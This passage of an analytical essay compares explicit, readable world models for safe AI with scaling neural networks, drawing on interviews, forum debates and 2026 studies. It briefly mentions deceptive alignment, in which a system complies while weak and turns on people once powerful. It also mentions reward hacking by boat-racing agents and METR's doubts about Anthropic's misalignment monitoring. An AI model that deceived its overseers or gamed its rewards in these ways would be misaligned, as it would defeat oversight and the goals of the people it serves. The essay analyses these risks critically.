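The case for explicit models also assumes that people can read them. In the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a critic denies that logical and probabilistic models are easier to interpret than neural networks. The post's example is a diagram in which rain or a sprinkler makes a sidewalk wet. Much of the diagram's apparent clarity comes from its English labels, and a computer that learned the same diagram from data might call the variables X1 and X2 instead.

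Xuan agreed that learned models often have uninformative names, but argued that a program's structure can still have parts whose roles people understand. One of Xuan's examples was a system that learns small programs to describe measurements over time. An analyst can check whether such a program contains a trend or a repeating cycle. Language models can also suggest better names for the variables in obscure code.

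Size is a more serious problem, since a model rich enough for general intelligence might be unreadable in any language. Xuan replied that people already use large symbolic models, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for simulating light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across the world. Perhaps no single person understands the whole of any of these models, but people can still design, inspect and improve them.

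These examples show that people can deliberately build models that are both large and readable, but not that a computer can learn one. Xuan acknowledged this, writing around 2022 that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, was "only in its infancy" at learning such models. The examples also cover physics, light and disease, for which scientists had good theories before anyone wrote the software, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what people want. Xuan also accepted that readability may reduce performance on some tasks, such as recognizing low-level visual patterns. A household robot would then still use a neural network for vision, so its safety would depend partly on a component that nobody can read.

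## The case for scaling and the evidence on each disagreement

People have tried for decades to build knowledge into AI systems by hand, and the results mostly favor scaling. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out whatever the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, connects this history to researcher Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to copy human thinking.

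The writer Gwern Branwen saw the same pattern when rereading years of notes on machine learning papers. According to the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, large language models had made the whole field of rewriting text in a different style obsolete. Other researchers had used computers to search for better network designs when they would have gained more by enlarging a standard network.

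The essay's prediction that automated theorem proving might soon take off looks very good now. In later notes, Branwen concedes some misses. Large companies gave the public direct access to their models, though Branwen had expected fear of bad publicity to stop them. Branwen had also expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered to mislead a network, but noted in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this. That prediction is the closest to Xuan's worry about reliability. The record of scaling is better evidence that networks can do a task than that they will do it reliably.

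Steinhardt draws a forecasting rule from this kind of record. People tend to look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which underestimates a fast-moving field, so Steinhardt prefers to measure how fast an ability has been improving and extend the trend. Xuan told The Cognitive Revolution that they forecast from "the inside view", by asking whether the way a system works could make it reliable enough. This approach could reveal a limit before it shows up in a trend, but it works badly when companies keep their methods secret.

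Another argument is that language models already contain a great deal of information about what people want. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research, told Transformer that a network trained on so much human writing picks up roughly normal values, which developers can then adjust. Systems that learn only from rewards lack this starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

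In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Barnett argues that GPT-4's behavior is evidence that alignment generalizes well. He finds it less plausible that GPT-4 understands morality without caring about it. He grants that smarter systems could be harder to align, but hopes that developers can work up to aligning them gradually, because judging an action is usually easier than producing it. The grading study by Sun and colleagues casts some doubt on that hope if models do the judging, though people did better.

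There is also the practical argument that companies are selling language models now, and a proof about a household robot does nothing to make those models safe. Xuan answered in the interview that customers will want assurance, particularly from agents that act for them, so systems with guarantees will win on the market once somebody shows that they are competitive. Investors haven't acted on this yet. Transformer reports that three startups pursuing learned world models or trial-and-error learning each raised at least $1 billion, while Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million. The world models attracting most of this money are neural networks, not the readable kind that Xuan wants.

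### Objections put to Xuan directly

When Xuan posted the 2022 talk, one commenter raised the problem of deceptive alignment, in which a system might comply with norms only while it is weak and turn on people once it is powerful. Xuan replied that the talk was mainly about which objective to give a system, and that whether a trained system really pursues its objective is a separate problem. Xuan worried less about that second problem because they favored planners like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses a neural network to guide an explicit search. With more computing power, such a planner gets closer to the best plan for the objective its designers wrote down. This reply is reasonable for the systems Xuan wants to build, but it doesn't address the risk of deception by a language model.

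Another commenter argued that human norms work only among humans, and would fail if we gave them to a society of octopuses. Rules about lobbying, for example, depend on a lobbyist being able to write only so many letters. Xuan thought that AI would mostly help people do existing jobs for some time, so existing rules could be extended gradually. Xuan conceded that the objection would be "very relevant" if the economy became automated abruptly, but added that satisfying everybody's preferences would then be even harder.

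Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, raised the same problem of timing in 2024. He cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would reach the level of a Nobel Prize winner across all fields within two or three years. Labenz doubted that society could agree on a role and a set of standards for each system in that time. His question led Xuan to concede that a general model could work out its own standards.

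The researcher Steven Byrnes questioned whether explicit models would stay readable. In a reply to *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he compared how many unlabeled parts each approach needs for the same problem. If a probabilistic program needs 5 and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is clearly easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can read either one, even though the program is smaller. Byrnes expected general intelligence to need models on this larger scale. His argument is a reason to start working on the readability of explicit models, but it doesn't support using neural networks instead, since he thought they were worse.

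### Reliability

Xuan's 2024 picture of language models as suited to jobs like copywriting is out of date. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Xuan doubted that models could do such work correctly 95 to 99 percent of the time, and an agent can take on long tasks well before it is that reliable.

The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50 percent and 80 percent of the time. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks, and is equally likely to fail in any minute of work, would complete 80 percent of tasks lasting about two and a half hours, 95 percent of tasks lasting 36 minutes, and 99 percent of tasks lasting seven minutes. But all these lengths grow together, so after about six doublings the agent would complete eight-hour tasks 99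 percent of the time. If progress continued at a steady pace, scaling would eventually reach Xuan's standard.

Progress may not stay steady, though. Transformer reports that the best language models are getting better at breaking large goals into smaller steps, but often aren't reliable on long tasks. In 2025, Xuan attributed such failures to agents' lack of coherent world models. The article describes two experiments on whether networks learn such models, with mixed results. In one, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board anyway. In the other, researchers trained networks to predict driving directions in New York City. Their predictions were nearly flawless, but the map implied by their internal activity was full of nonsensical routes. So a network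 can learn a world model from sequences alone, but good predictions don't prove that it has learned a coherent one.

Some advocates of scaling share the concern about reliability. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted no major progress in self-driving cars within two years, even if robotics suddenly improved, because of the "extreme nines" of safety that driving requires. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, according to Transformer. Learned systems can evidently become dependable enough to sell, but Waymo's needed an enormous amount of practice at a single job. That is closer to Xuan's picture of specialized services than to a general model that does everything.

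### Understanding goals

The comparison between CLIPS and GPT-4V is too old to show whether structured methods still perform better. A fair test would give a current model the same map and rules as CLIPS and have both assist real people.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability, choosing one's own goals, in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In each round of their alchemy game, a player picks one of six potions to make, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. Some recipes contain clues to others. After 144 rounds, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones, so earlier exploration helps.

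They compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored gradually and differed a lot from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept making it or performed surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were much alike. Asking some models to reason step by step, or to act like the student participants, helped only a little. GPT-5's main runs used minimal reasoning, but the conclusions also held for GPT-5.4 when it played the on-screen version that people had played.

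The models were not asked to infer other people's goals, so these results don't show that they misread those goals. The results do suggest that an assistant shouldn't guess what someone wants from what it would choose itself. An earlier comment by xuan may explain the sameness. Xuan suggested seeing a language model as a mixture of speakers with different aims. If raters score every answer on one scale of goodness, training concentrates the model on the few aims that score well. Xuan expected more variety to survive if raters answered different questions, such as whether a text is interesting or accurate. Molinaro and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a developer could by training two copies of a model on different kinds of ratings.

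### Assurance

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the company's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

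The demand for assurance has held up better than the rest of Xuan's case. A safety argument based on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models improve, so scaling removes the main reason for reassurance. But METR's criticisms don't imply that Anthropic needs a theorem. Better monitoring and more demanding tests could address many of those criticisms, and would be available much sooner than a mathematical account of what a language model will do.

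### When a language model writes the program

The remaining disagreement is partly about words. In a 2024 forum debate, a skeptic who recommended Xuan's work wanted to distinguish language models from systems that merely include one, arguing that it is easier to imagine scaling up a language model alone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had mocked this kind of distinction by inventing a person who denies that humans reached the moon, because it took humans plus culture, organizations and science. The skeptic replied that the distinction still matters for forecasting, because if progress depends on the added parts, a bigger model alone won't deliver it.

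Mathematics in late 2026 is a good example of how much the two can do together. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many hard problems. The proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A month later a startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, also with a Lean certificate.

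In 2024, Xuan doubted that AI would come anywhere close to automating science by 2028. AI has already progressed faster than Xuan expected in the central work of mathematics, which is finding and proving new results. Laboratory science is different because, as Xuan pointed out at the time, somebody still has to run the experiments.

Like guaranteed safe AI, these systems nonetheless use a program that people understand to check the proposals of a network that nobody fully understands. Checkers are also part of training. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to training in which software marks the model's answers. But a conjecture comes with an exact statement of what would count as a proof, and nobody has a comparable statement of what would count as a harmless action. Success with Lean therefore shows that the verifier can work, but the specification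 and the world model still have to be written.

Language models can help write the world model. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which a language model reads a description of a situation and writes a probabilistic program for it. The paper uses such programs to train language models, in a procedure called Program-based Posterior Training. A language model invents a situation, such as a tournament with a few known results, and questions about it, such as how strong one player is. It then writes a program for how hidden facts, like strength, produce the results. Running the program backward, from the results to the hidden facts, gives a probability for each possible answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

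The researchers then train a smaller language model to reproduce those probabilities by minimizing

−Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the program gives to answer k, and qₖ is the probability that the model gives to it. The total is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A model that puts all its confidence in the likeliest answer therefore does badly if the evidence leaves room for doubt.

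The dataset contains 14,912 situations and 59,633 questions about sports, healthcare and general topics. Zhang and colleagues used it to train two small open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2 with 7 billion. They tested the models on patterns of evidence absent from training, such as a player who usually wins but loses once. These are the main results for Llama:

| Test | Before training | After training |
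|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human judgments about sports (R², 1 is perfect) | 0.509 | 0.775 |
| Average error on OpenEstimate, a test of numerical estimates | 29.0 | 23.3 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam | 0.281 | 0.112 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy at recommending flights (guessing gets 33%) | 37.8% | 39.3% |

The improvement in calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) is less impressive than it looks, because just rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced the gap between the two on MMLU to 0.100. Combining rescaling with training reduced it further, to 0.069. Training on the full set of probabilities worked better than training on the average answer alone, which suggests that the model learned something from the program's uncertainty.

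Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was further from the programs' answers than the untrained Llama was. This is weak evidence against Gemini, because correctness is defined by the programs' answers, and Gemini may have made different assumptions about the tournament. The human judgments are a more independent test, and programs from the earlier method scored 0.769 against them, almost the same as the trained network. A network can apparently learn to match the structured method at inferring a player's strength from a few results. There is less reason to think it can do the same at working out what somebody wants, because the gain was small on flights, where an assistant makes recommendations over several rounds.

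Xuan had favored combinations of this kind. *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta Learning as Models of Cognition* (2024), a commentary Xuan co-wrote, recommends training deep networks to approximate the slow calculations of probabilistic programs. Xuan's former research group, ProbComp, also aims to scale. Its *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026) describes a "scaling roadmap" for probabilistic programs that engineers write in part, with computers learning the rest from data or generating it from ordinary language.

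ProbComp's approach keeps the program when the system is in use, so people can test and debug it, while Program-based Posterior Training keeps only the network. Zhang and colleagues checked some of the generated programs against existing ones and against human judgments, and say that future work should add human audits. If a program contained a bad assumption about how a disease causes symptoms, the network may have learned it, and a doctor who notices the resulting error can't find the assumption by reading the network.
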